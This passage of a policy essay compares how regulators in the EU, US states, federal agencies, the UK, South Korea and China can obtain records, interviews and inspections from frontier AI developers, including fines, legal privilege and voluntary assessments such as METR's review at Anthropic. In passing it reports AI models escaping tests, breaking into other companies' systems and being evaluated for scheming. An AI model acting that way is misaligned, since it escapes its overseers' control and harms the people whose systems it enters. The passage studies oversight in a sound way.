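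Bank law avoids this problem. A company needs a licence to take deposits, so the supervisor has a complete list of banks. The supervisor can also examine all of a bank's affairs, so it does not need to know in advance which of them matter. New York similarly requires large AI developers to identify themselves in disclosure statements, while SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. But a regulator cannot tell from a company's name and address which models it runs internally or how capable they are.

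Both state laws require a developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model or to use it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which leaves another gap. If 300 engineers have relied on a model for two months, the company might still call that testing and not review the risks until the model is already part of everyday work.

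Two facts partly reduce the problem of circularity. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and regulators know most of their names. The US Supreme Court also rejected a similar argument in *Endicott Johnson Corp. v. Perkins* (1943), where a shoe manufacturer refused to hand over payroll records from factories that it said were not covered by a federal labour law. The Court enforced the subpoena because the official in charge was entitled to gather the facts before deciding whether the law applied. An attorney general could cite this principle against a developer that denied having a covered model. DIGIT would find it harder to do so, because it may have no subpoena to enforce.

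Even a strong subpoena power does not help a regulator that does not know what to ask for, as with the RubyGems incident that OpenAI did not report to the AI Office. Employees can supply some of the missing information, but requiring developers to list their internal models regularly would be more reliable. DIGIT could try to do this by adding a question to its disclosure form about which models above the threshold a company uses internally and since when. If a court accepted that the question was within DIGIT's powers, each important new internal model would probably count as a material change and require an updated statement. The attorney general would then know which model's records to subpoena.

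### Federal powers in the United States

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's executive order on AI required frontier developers to tell the US government about their plans to train models using more than 10^26 operations, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their own adversarial safety tests. The Department of Commerce proposed detailed rules with quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized them. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

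Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies for national defence. Section 705 allowed the President to require reports, inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony. In principle, the government could have used it to question a developer's staff about a model that nobody outside the company had seen, but the order required only reports. Officials would also have had to connect any question to national defence, which is easier for questions about the security of model weights than for questions about how managers treat dissent.

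The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has a more durable power. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets it order companies, without suspecting a breach, to answer written questions about their "organization, business, conduct, practices, management", and their relations with other companies. The reference to management makes the section unusually suitable for questions about culture. The FTC could ask every large developer how many launches its safety staff tried to delay in the past two years, and how many they succeeded in delaying.

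The FTC has used section 6(b) on AI companies. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. In September 2025 it asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about companion chatbots and how the companies test them for harm to children before and after release. The second set of questions bears more directly on safety culture, since a company that has never tested for such harm has to admit it or avoid the question.

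The FTC uses Section 6(b) to produce studies, which can be slow. It sent orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. A frontier developer might release a dozen models in that time. Companies also answer in writing, so they can polish their wording, as they can under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act. To question people under oath, the FTC must generally open an investigation into a possible breach and use other powers.

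The Paperwork Reduction Act also limits Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studies, but this hardly affects frontier AI. A federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies, and the FTC often stays below that number. This could produce a thin sample in an industry like retail, but nine orders would cover most of the important frontier developers in the United States.

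The 2023 order, section 6(b) and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill differ in who could ask for information and what they could ask for:

| Proposal or power | Who could ask? | For what? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Department of Commerce | Training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Section 6(b) | FTC | Written answers about a company's business, practices and management | In force |
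| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Code, training data and model weights | Introduced in 2025 |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give officials deeper access to models than any US law does now. Government scientists could use the weights to test a model for scheming or for ways of escaping human control, both of which the bill names as subjects for evaluation. Unlike the AI Office under the first ground of Article 92, they would not have to show that earlier answers had been insufficient. As with evaluations under Article 92, officials would learn little from code and weights about how people at the company make decisions.

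Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The bill gives an important role to outside evaluators, who would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would need convincing evidence before a launch, when the developer holds nearly all of it. The bill's usefulness would therefore depend heavily on what evaluators may see and what they must report to the government. If evaluators could choose what to report, developers might prefer to hire those who reported least.

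Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, although the company promised to rewrite that part. Other federal plans also make the future of New York's and California's laws uncertain. Spangler notes that Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. StateScoop reported that in June 2026 a group of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would pre-empt state rules. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. That would fund many more tests but would not by itself oblige developers to provide their models. If Congress displaced the state laws without creating a federal duty to report, officials would know less about internal models than they will under the RAISE Act.

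### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is one of the few AI laws outside the EU that let officials enter a company's premises. Under Article 40, the Ministry of Science and ICT can require an AI company to submit materials, and can send officials to the company's offices to examine books, documents and other items. The ministry can use these powers when it discovers or suspects a breach of certain duties, or receives a report or complaint about one.

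These duties include assessing and reducing risks throughout the life of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, and having a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Korean officials could therefore visit a developer's office to check whether it follows its incident procedure in practice. The AI Office's power to inspect does not extend to the equivalent duties of model developers. However, the Korean power is investigative, so the ministry needs a suspicion or a complaint before it can visit.

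South Korea is unlikely to use its investigative power often at first. The government announced a grace period of at least a year for fines and said it would open fact-finding investigations only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer. Most of the leading American companies also keep their safety teams and records outside South Korea, so an inspection of their Seoul offices might reach mainly sales staff.

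Article 19 of China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* lets the authorities inspect generative AI services as part of their ordinary duties, without first suspecting a violation. Providers must cooperate and, when asked, explain the sources, size and types of their training data, their rules for labelling data and how their algorithms work. They must also provide the technical and data support that inspectors need. Officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

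Article 19 mainly covers technical subjects, but its duty to explain can help an inspector understand a decision. A company asked how its labelling rules work might have to say who wrote them and why they changed. However, the regulations serve different purposes from a bank-style culture assessment. They address safety, but they also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that the state considers subversive. An inspector who asks why staff overruled a warning may be enforcing censorship, so employees would have good reason to be guarded.

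The Interim Measures also exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering a service to the public in mainland China. Under these rules, Chinese inspectors therefore face the same difficulty as regulators elsewhere when a developer keeps its most capable model for internal use. China's broader cybersecurity and data laws may still let the authorities obtain information about these models.

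### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the largest government teams for testing frontier models, but no law gives it a right to obtain models, documents or interviews from developers, who decide what to provide. The government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to regulate the companies working on the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. By early December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, which makes new compulsory powers unlikely in the near future.

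British law contains a fairly complete set of information powers that legislators could copy. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can demand information, commission a report from a skilled person, require staff to attend interviews during an investigation, and enter and inspect premises. The Act covers some chatbots, such as those that search several websites or let users share content with one another. Under the Act, Ofcom could therefore interview an AI developer's employee about how a covered chatbot came to show illegal material, but not about a failed containment test on an unreleased model.

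## Refusal, legal privilege and premises abroad

A company that receives a demand for its records can ignore it, delay, send a misleading answer or claim a legal right to withhold something. Banks rarely refuse outright, because the authorities can revoke their licences as a last resort. Frontier AI developers need no licence, so their regulators depend on fines and court orders. Most of the records these regulators want are in the United States.

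### What a bank risks

In Britain, if a firm refuses without a reasonable excuse, section 177 of the Financial Services and Markets Act allows a court to impose contempt penalties on its directors or officers as well as the firm. Those individuals risk up to two years in prison. The section also makes it a crime to falsify, conceal or destroy a document that a person knows or suspects is relevant to an investigation that is under way or likely. A manager who deletes a chat after hearing that the regulator is interested could therefore commit the offence before any letter arrives. If the firm still refuses, a magistrate can issue a warrant under section 176 for the police to search for the documents.

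US regulators can fine a bank for each day a violation lasts and ban individuals from the industry. Under section 481 of Title 12, a national bank can forfeit its charter if one of its affiliates refuses to give examiners information. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

In 2018 Rabobank's Californian subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct the OCC, its federal supervisor, and forfeited about $369 million. It had given examiners false information about its anti-money-laundering controls, including about a consultant's reports on their weaknesses, rather than turning the examiners away. To someone assessing the bank's culture, the concealment would be as informative as the reports, because managers who hide bad news from a supervisor probably do not welcome it from their staff either.

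### What an AI developer risks

The AI Act's fines for refusal fall on companies, not on their employees. For models, the European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. This ceiling applies if a provider ignores an information request, gives a false or incomplete answer, or withholds a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, so a company that carelessly forgot to search a chat channel could be liable.

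For AI systems such as ChatGPT, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments* refers to two maximum fines in Article 99. Defying a binding decision falls under Article 99(4), which has the same maximum as Article 101. Giving false, incomplete or misleading information falls under Article 99(5). Its maximum is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Steptoe's *What Are the Risks in Case of Non-Compliance* (2024). The same provider could therefore be fined up to €600 million for defying a decision and up to €200 million for a misleading answer.

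The AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments, which build up daily until the company complies. The maximum is 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a provider with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.74 million a day, or up to €82 million after 30 days and €1 billion after a year. Article 75c is clumsily worded and could be read as allowing 5% of annual turnover for each day, or €1 billion a day, but a court would be unlikely to accept that reading because the payments must be proportionate.

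| What the provider does | Maximum for a model | Maximum for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores a request | €600 million | Nothing for a simple request; €600 million plus €2.74 million a day for a decision |
| Gives a misleading answer | €600 million | €200 million |
| Refuses an evaluation or inspection | €600 million for refusing an evaluation | €600 million plus €2.74 million a day for refusing an inspection |

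Under the maximum fines for AI systems, open defiance can cost a company three times as much as a misleading answer, before any daily payments. An unscrupulous company would therefore send the misleading answer. The AI Office can make this less attractive by asking for original records, because forging a log is harder and riskier than describing it too favourably.

A company could also compare the cost of refusing with the penalty for any violation its records would prove. A prohibited practice, such as manipulating users in a way that causes them serious harm, can bring a fine of 7% of turnover, according to the legal text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. For this provider, that would be €1.4 billion. If it instead refused to comply with a binding decision, the fine and daily payments would take 292 days to add up to the same amount.

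The Commission cannot impose daily penalty payments on model developers. Article 101 mentions such payments in a sentence about how to calculate penalties, but it does not give the Commission the power to impose them, and a court is unlikely to infer that power from a passing reference. A developer willing to pay one large fine could therefore withhold its records, at least until the Commission restarted the process with a new request.

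The Commission has usually fined companies well below the maximum for similar conduct under competition law. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for misleading answers about its purchase of WhatsApp, when the maximum was 1% of turnover. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million, or 0.15% of turnover, because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection. At that rate, a provider with €20 billion in turnover would pay €30 million, which some companies might be willing to pay to delete embarrassing messages.

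Delay is usually safer for a company than refusal. The European Commission's implementing regulation on model proceedings lets a company ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. A company can also dispute whether the AI Office needs each item, but how it could take that dispute to court is less clear. Article 75a gives companies an express right to challenge a binding decision about an AI system, but Article 91 has no such clause for requests about models. A developer could ask the EU courts to annul the request, arguing that the request is binding, or it could refuse and contest any fine.

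A model provider is unlikely to avoid a fine by waiting for the case to expire. The Commission has five years from the provider's conduct to impose a fine, and each information request, request for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period. The total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a similar rule for AI systems, under which six investigative steps would restart the period, as Rijo reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026).

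Losing access to the European market would worry most developers more than a fine. In September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can also keep a model off the market temporarily before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. Refusing to hand over a staff survey would not meet these conditions, but refusing to explain how a model escaped from a test might help meet them, because the Commission could not then rule out another escape.

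In the United States, a state attorney general whose subpoena goes unanswered asks a judge to enforce it, and the judge can impose daily fines for contempt. New York's attorney general did this in 2022 in an investigation under section 63(12), the power the office would probably use against an AI developer. A judge fined Donald Trump $10,000 a day for failing to comply with a subpoena for documents, and the total reached $110,000. That amount would be trivial for a frontier developer, but judges can set fines high enough to make a particular company comply.

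### Legal privilege

Legal privilege lets people seek legal advice without creating evidence against themselves. It matters for culture assessments because lawyers often lead a company's internal inquiry into a serious incident. Their interview notes may record who gave a warning and who ignored it.

Section 413 of the British Act protects communications with a professional legal adviser for the purpose of legal advice, and communications with other people for the purpose of legal proceedings. English law treats in-house lawyers like outside ones, but counts only staff with authority to seek legal advice as the client. Notes of an interview with an ordinary trader are therefore generally protected only if the firm reasonably expected litigation. Section 413 does not protect anything someone holds in order to further a crime.

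Privilege is much narrower under EU rules. During a competition inspection near Manchester, Commission officials copied two emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the Court of Justice held that privilege did not cover the emails, because an employed lawyer depends on the employer and is less independent than a lawyer in private practice. *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982) limits privilege to lawyers entitled to practise in a member state. It would therefore not cover advice from a San Francisco law firm or a developer's own general counsel.

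The AI Act does not mention legal privilege, and the Court has not ruled on whether *Akzo* applies to it. The Commission enforces both the AI Act and competition law with similar powers, which is a good reason to expect that *Akzo* does apply. But the recitals to the 2026 amendments require the AI Office to respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights when it supervises AI systems. In a 2024 tax case, the Court held that the Charter's protection of private communications covers legal advice from a lawyer in any field of law. That ruling helps companies that consult outside lawyers in Europe, but it does not overturn the *Akzo* rule on in-house lawyers.

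Whether legal advice is protected could also depend on who carries out the inspection. Irish law generally protects advice from in-house lawyers, so such advice might be safe if Irish officials inspected a Dublin office on the AI Office's behalf.

| Record | British financial regulator | AI Office, if *Akzo* applies | US state attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice from an in-house lawyer | Protected | Available | Usually protected |
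| Legal advice from an outside lawyer in the EU | Protected | Protected if it concerns the company's legal defence | Usually protected |
| Legal advice from an American law firm | Protected | Probably available | Usually protected |
| Ordinary test log copied to a lawyer | Available | Available | Available |

Companies cannot make ordinary records privileged by sending a copy to a lawyer. After a large data breach at the bank Capital One, its lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons. An AI developer that always reviews failed safety tests would struggle to withhold a review just because a lawyer had requested it.

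Privilege does less harm to an inquiry when officials can question the people involved. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court refused to let the tax authorities see what employees had told the company's lawyers about payments to foreign officials, noting that the authorities could question the employees themselves. A bank examiner or an attorney general can question staff at a bank or AI developer under their authority, but the AI Office cannot compel a model developer's staff to attend an interview. If the only frank account of an incident is in an outside lawyer's notes, the AI Office may never obtain it.

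### Giving privileged papers to a regulator

An American company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to a regulator usually loses the privilege against everyone else. In *In re Pacific Pictures Corp.* (2012), the federal appeals court for California and other western states refused to make an exception for disclosures to the government. A developer in San Francisco that gave the AI Office its lawyers' account of an incident might have to give the same account to people suing it in California.

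In 2006 Congress provided that a person who gives privileged information to a banking supervisor during supervision keeps the privilege against others (12 U.S.C. § 1828(x)). The section covers disclosures to federal and state supervisors, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and foreign banking authorities. Agencies and banks have long disputed whether examiners can demand privileged papers. The section does not settle that dispute, but it makes it much easier for banks to share the papers voluntarily. For example, a bank can show its supervisor a candid legal memo about a failed control and still withhold it from customers who sue.

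AI developers have no equivalent protection for privileged material they give to a regulator. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot use that law to obtain them from the state, but the exemption does not preserve privilege in a lawsuit. Federal judges can order that a disclosure made in a case before them does not waive privilege, but a developer answering a regulator's letter has no such case in which to seek an order.

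American courts generally do not treat truly compelled disclosure as a waiver of privilege, so a developer that must disclose a document is better protected than one that volunteers it. The developer must object first to get this protection, which means that even a cooperative company has to resist the AI Office to protect itself in California. Legislators could copy section 1828(x), the banking provision, or the similar clause for reports to the federal government in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. An American clause could also cover disclosures to the AI Office, as section 1828(x) does for foreign banking supervisors.

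### Self-incrimination

Privilege concerns conversations with lawyers. The right against self-incrimination concerns a person's own answers, and it gives individuals much more protection than companies.

In Britain, a person in a compulsory interview under the Financial Services and Markets Act must answer even if the answer is incriminating. This lets the regulator learn what happened, but section 174 generally bars the use of the statement against that person in a criminal trial, or in proceedings to fine them for market abuse, unless they raise it first. Prosecutions for lying in the interview are an exception.

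For companies under investigation by the Commission, the main case is *Orkem v Commission* (1989), about a suspected plastics cartel. The Court of Justice held that a company must answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if they help to prove a breach. But the Commission cannot make the company admit the breach. Under this rule, the AI Office could ask who received a warning about a model, on what date, and what each person did next. It could not demand that the company explain why it had failed to assess systemic risk properly, because any direct answer would concede the failure. This limit should do little damage to a culture assessment, which depends on detailed accounts of events and does not require an admission.

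EU law gives individuals a fuller right to silence than it gives companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), Italy's securities regulator had fined a man €50,000 for not answering questions about suspected insider dealing. The Court of Justice held that people may stay silent if their answers could expose them to criminal charges or to administrative penalties severe enough to count as criminal. They cannot refuse to attend the hearing or use the right as a delaying tactic.

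An engineer questioned by AI Office inspectors about a chatbot will seldom need the right to stay silent, because the AI Act's penalties for such systems fall on the company. An engineer who ran a test in which an AI agent broke into another company's computers might be more cautious, since hacking is a crime in every EU country. If the engineer stays silent, the AI Office can still impose daily payments on the company to obtain complete answers during the inspection. This would give the company a strong reason to find another employee who knows what happened.

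American companies cannot claim the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court established this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) it required a company's president to hand over business records that might incriminate him. Individuals can still refuse to testify, so an attorney general can get an executive's messages from the company even if the executive declines to explain them.

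### Limits on searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution normally requires officials to get a warrant before they search business premises without consent. There is an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners know when they enter the business that inspectors will visit. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a junkyard that dismantled cars, the Supreme Court set three conditions for inspections without a warrant:

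1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
3. The law makes inspections regular and predictable, and limits the inspectors' discretion.

The Court has been reluctant to add industries to the exception. When it declined to add hotels in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four industries in the previous 45 years: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a junkyard. Hotels need licences and must follow many rules, but the Court considered these too general. It also noted that running a hotel does not inherently pose a clear and significant danger to the public.

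AI development would probably not qualify today. It has no long history of inspection, developers need no licence, and the state laws mostly require publication and reporting. The government's best argument would be the danger, which is easier to show for a model that can break into other companies' computers than for a hotel. A federal licensing law with scheduled inspections would strengthen the government's case, though a court could still ask why the inspectors had not obtained a warrant.

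Congress could create routine inspections of AI developers without relying on the exception. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Court required warrants for workplace safety inspections but did not require suspicion of a particular breach. An inspector can obtain a warrant by showing that a neutral plan selected the business, for example one that covers every company of a certain type in turn. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act currently gives officials a right to enter a developer's premises.

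In the EU, the most important limit is the Charter's protection of private life and communications, which also covers business premises. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office can ask national authorities to bring in the police if a company obstructs an inspection. In competition cases, the Commission needs reasonably serious evidence of a breach before it inspects. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled decisions to inspect French supermarket groups because the Commission had not properly recorded the supplier interviews on which it based its suspicions.

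A court might read a similar evidence requirement into Article 75a to satisfy the Charter, so the AI Office would be wise to keep good notes of what informants tell it, even if it believes it could inspect without them.

### Premises and records in the United States

The AI Act applies to providers that put models or systems on the EU market, wherever the providers are based (amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke). But AI Office inspectors can enter premises only in the EU, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. According to Soares, Google reported in September 2026 that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test. The AI Office could visit the workplace of the staff responsible for that test only if it were invited.

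A power to request information in writing can extend much further abroad than a power to inspect premises, but general wording in a statute may not be enough to give it that reach. In 2017 the UK's Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and corruption, handed a demand for documents to an executive of the American engineering company KBR at a meeting in London. KBR's parent company had no business premises in Britain. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that Parliament had not given the Serious Fraud Office power to demand documents that a foreign company held abroad. The AI Act avoids much of this difficulty because it expressly covers foreign providers, and Article 91 allows requests to any of them.

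EU judges have also been sympathetic to demands for records stored outside the EU. In 2024 Commission officials inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, over possible foreign subsidies, and asked for employees' mailboxes stored on servers in China. The president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand, reasoning that the Commission must be able to obtain information from foreign companies whose conduct affects the EU market. The ruling was provisional and concerned a different law, but the same reasoning would help the AI Office if inspectors in a Dublin office asked to see chatbot records on an American server.

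Most model developers outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they put a model on the market there. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, the representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, answers the AI Office's reasoned requests and cooperates with it. If the representative believes the developer is breaking its obligations, it must give up the role and tell the AI Office why. Mätzler describes appointing a representative as part of the preparation the AI Office now expects.

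A representative may be a small service company with a copy of the official file. It can receive letters for the developer, but it has no reason to hold engineers' messages or drafts of a safety report, so inspecting its office would reveal little about how a developer in California makes decisions. The developer remains responsible for finding and sending those records.

Fines give foreign developers a reason to comply, as long as the Commission can collect them. American courts do not normally enforce other countries' penal fines. A company with subsidiaries, bank accounts and paying customers in the EU has assets there that national authorities can seize, but a developer that only publishes its model's weights online may have none. Withdrawing its model from the market would also have limited effect, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them.

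Political pressure may affect how firmly the Commission acts. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. A large fine on OpenAI for withholding emails could start a trade dispute, so the Commission might prefer a smaller fine or a negotiated disclosure even where its legal case is strong.

When a foreign bank applies to open a US branch, the Federal Reserve can consider whether the bank has given adequate assurances that it will supply information about its operations abroad. A bank that gives none may be refused. The AI Act has no comparable step, because developers do not need the AI Office's permission to launch a model. Legislators could require a developer to promise access to records and staff abroad before it sells a frontier model in the EU.

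### Trade secrets

A company cannot refuse an AI Office request on the ground that the answer contains trade secrets, but the AI Office must keep the information confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to protect source code and other business secrets, use adequate cybersecurity and ask only for data they strictly need. EU officials have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs, and outside experts who evaluate a model must accept the same duty.

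Under sections 348 and 352 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act, a person who wrongly discloses confidential information that a financial regulator has obtained can face up to two years in prison. Such penalties help regulators as well as companies, because a developer that trusts officials with its secrets has less reason to dispute every request. However, no penalty can undo the theft of a frontier model's weights, which is another reason for officials to read the most sensitive material on site.

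### Access to the Commission's file

The Commission may find it hardest to handle secrets that other people have given it, because a company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence against it. That evidence might include a competitor's security practices or a former employee's account of a rushed launch.

Once a model developer has the Commission's preliminary findings, it can ask to see the file. It has at least 21 days to reply to them, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting documents. The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. A small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions. The developer must name them in advance, and they may not tell it what they have read.

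These outside advisers can check whether the Commission has ignored evidence in the company's favour, without the company's own engineers learning how a competitor secures its models. If an adviser takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years after the investigation, both the adviser and the company must inform the Commission. The adviser must also confirm that they no longer have the documents. The arrangement still depends partly on trust, because advisers cannot forget what they have read.

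People who supply documents must identify their business secrets, justify each claim and provide a version the company can see. If they miss the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. A large developer can pay lawyers to do this, but a former tester supplying old messages may need help from the AI Office.

The rules are riskier for people who come forward voluntarily. Under the implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies a document agrees that the accused company's side may get access to it. The Commission can withhold or redact a document even from outside advisers, but only in exceptional cases where the likely harm outweighs the company's need to see it. A tester's fear of being recognised could qualify, but some testers will decide not to send a document because they cannot be sure of that beforehand.

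For AI systems, the basic rules are in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75d AI Act Safeguards and further specification*. Companies see the file through "negotiated disclosure", in which the parties agree on who may read what, and the AI Office decides if they cannot. On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules that would add detail. As Rijo describes them, companies would get access through outside advisers, much as in cases about models. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

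The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports these safeguards but recommends stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. That would help outside evaluators, who may depend on developers for future work, as well as former employees. A simple improvement would be to let informants request a confidentiality decision before they hand anything over.

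Confidentiality rules can also limit how long the AI Office keeps its evidence. Article 78 requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. If the AI Office requests a developer's incident log to check compliance in 2026, the company could ask it to delete the log when the check is complete. An assessor in 2028 would then have no baseline for judging whether the company had become quicker to fix problems. The AI Office could avoid this by stating in the original request that it will use the log to monitor compliance over several years.

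## Voluntary access compared with compulsory powers

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside researchers work inside the company for a time, although no law required it. If developers will share their files voluntarily, a regulator might be able to judge their safety culture without compulsory powers. Compulsion might even make the evidence worse, because people are careful about what they tell someone who can punish them.

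### Whether compulsion makes people less candid

An employee who knows that an answer could lead to a fine will probably say less. The company's lawyers will want to check every document and attend every interview. Staff who expect officials to read their messages may also stop writing down their doubts, and an assessor would then lose some of the best evidence of how the company makes decisions.

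In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots feared punishment because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details. FAA rules bar the use of the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

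A 2001 Danish law made it an offence for aviation staff not to report incidents, and guaranteed confidentiality and freedom from punishment to those who did. Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year under the law, up from about 15 the year before. The figures show that people under a legal duty to report can still report a great deal, provided their reports cannot be used against them. The duty and the protection began together, so it is unclear from the figures which mattered more.

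Employees often keep quiet about concerns for reasons that have little to do with regulators. Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, and 85% of them recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as negative or as troublemakers. A voluntary assessment does not remove that fear, and could increase it if employees suspect that an assessor invited by management will report back to it.

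The worry about written records is better founded. In 2024 a US judge who ruled that Google, a frontier AI developer, had illegally monopolised online search criticised "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". Google's internal chats had been deleted after 24 hours by default. However, Google was guarding against lawsuits as well as regulators, and AI developers will face lawsuits whether or not anyone supervises them. Financial regulators require firms to keep records. In September 2022 US agencies fined 16 financial firms a total of $1.8 billion, largely because staff had discussed business on personal phones and the firms had not kept the messages. Such fines help preserve what staff write, but they cannot make staff put their doubts in writing.

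The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which has examined failures in patient care in England since 2023, can require people to attend interviews and answer questions but cannot punish anyone. Disclosing what they say is generally an offence, unless there is a serious continuing risk to patients or the High Court orders disclosure. Under similar rules, an assessor of AI developers could summon a tester but would be banned from passing the tester's answers to the officials who impose fines. The drawback is that an assessor who heard about a breach would often have to leave those officials to discover it for themselves.

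### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The most extensive voluntary access so far went to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

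METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much AI itself contributed. It estimated that capabilities on well-specified tasks were growing at about twice the earlier rate, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. As a result, readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors do the same. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions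 and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

METR saw the evidence that the redactions withheld from the public, so they do not show that Anthropic hid anything from its assessors. The choice of subject limited what the assessment could show about culture more than the redactions did. METR interviewed staff directly, but its assessment was about the speed of research and did not cover whether employees can object to a launch or what happens to those who do.

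METR's access revealed one discrepancy that would interest a culture assessor. METR had read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence is consistent with the central estimate but leaves out the doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

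The inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank learned much by comparing original reports with the summaries that directors received. An assessor at Anthropic could compare the two risk reports in the same way, and ask who left out the doubt, who approved the change and whether anyone objected. The omission may have an innocent explanation, such as a wish to keep a technical subject simple.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

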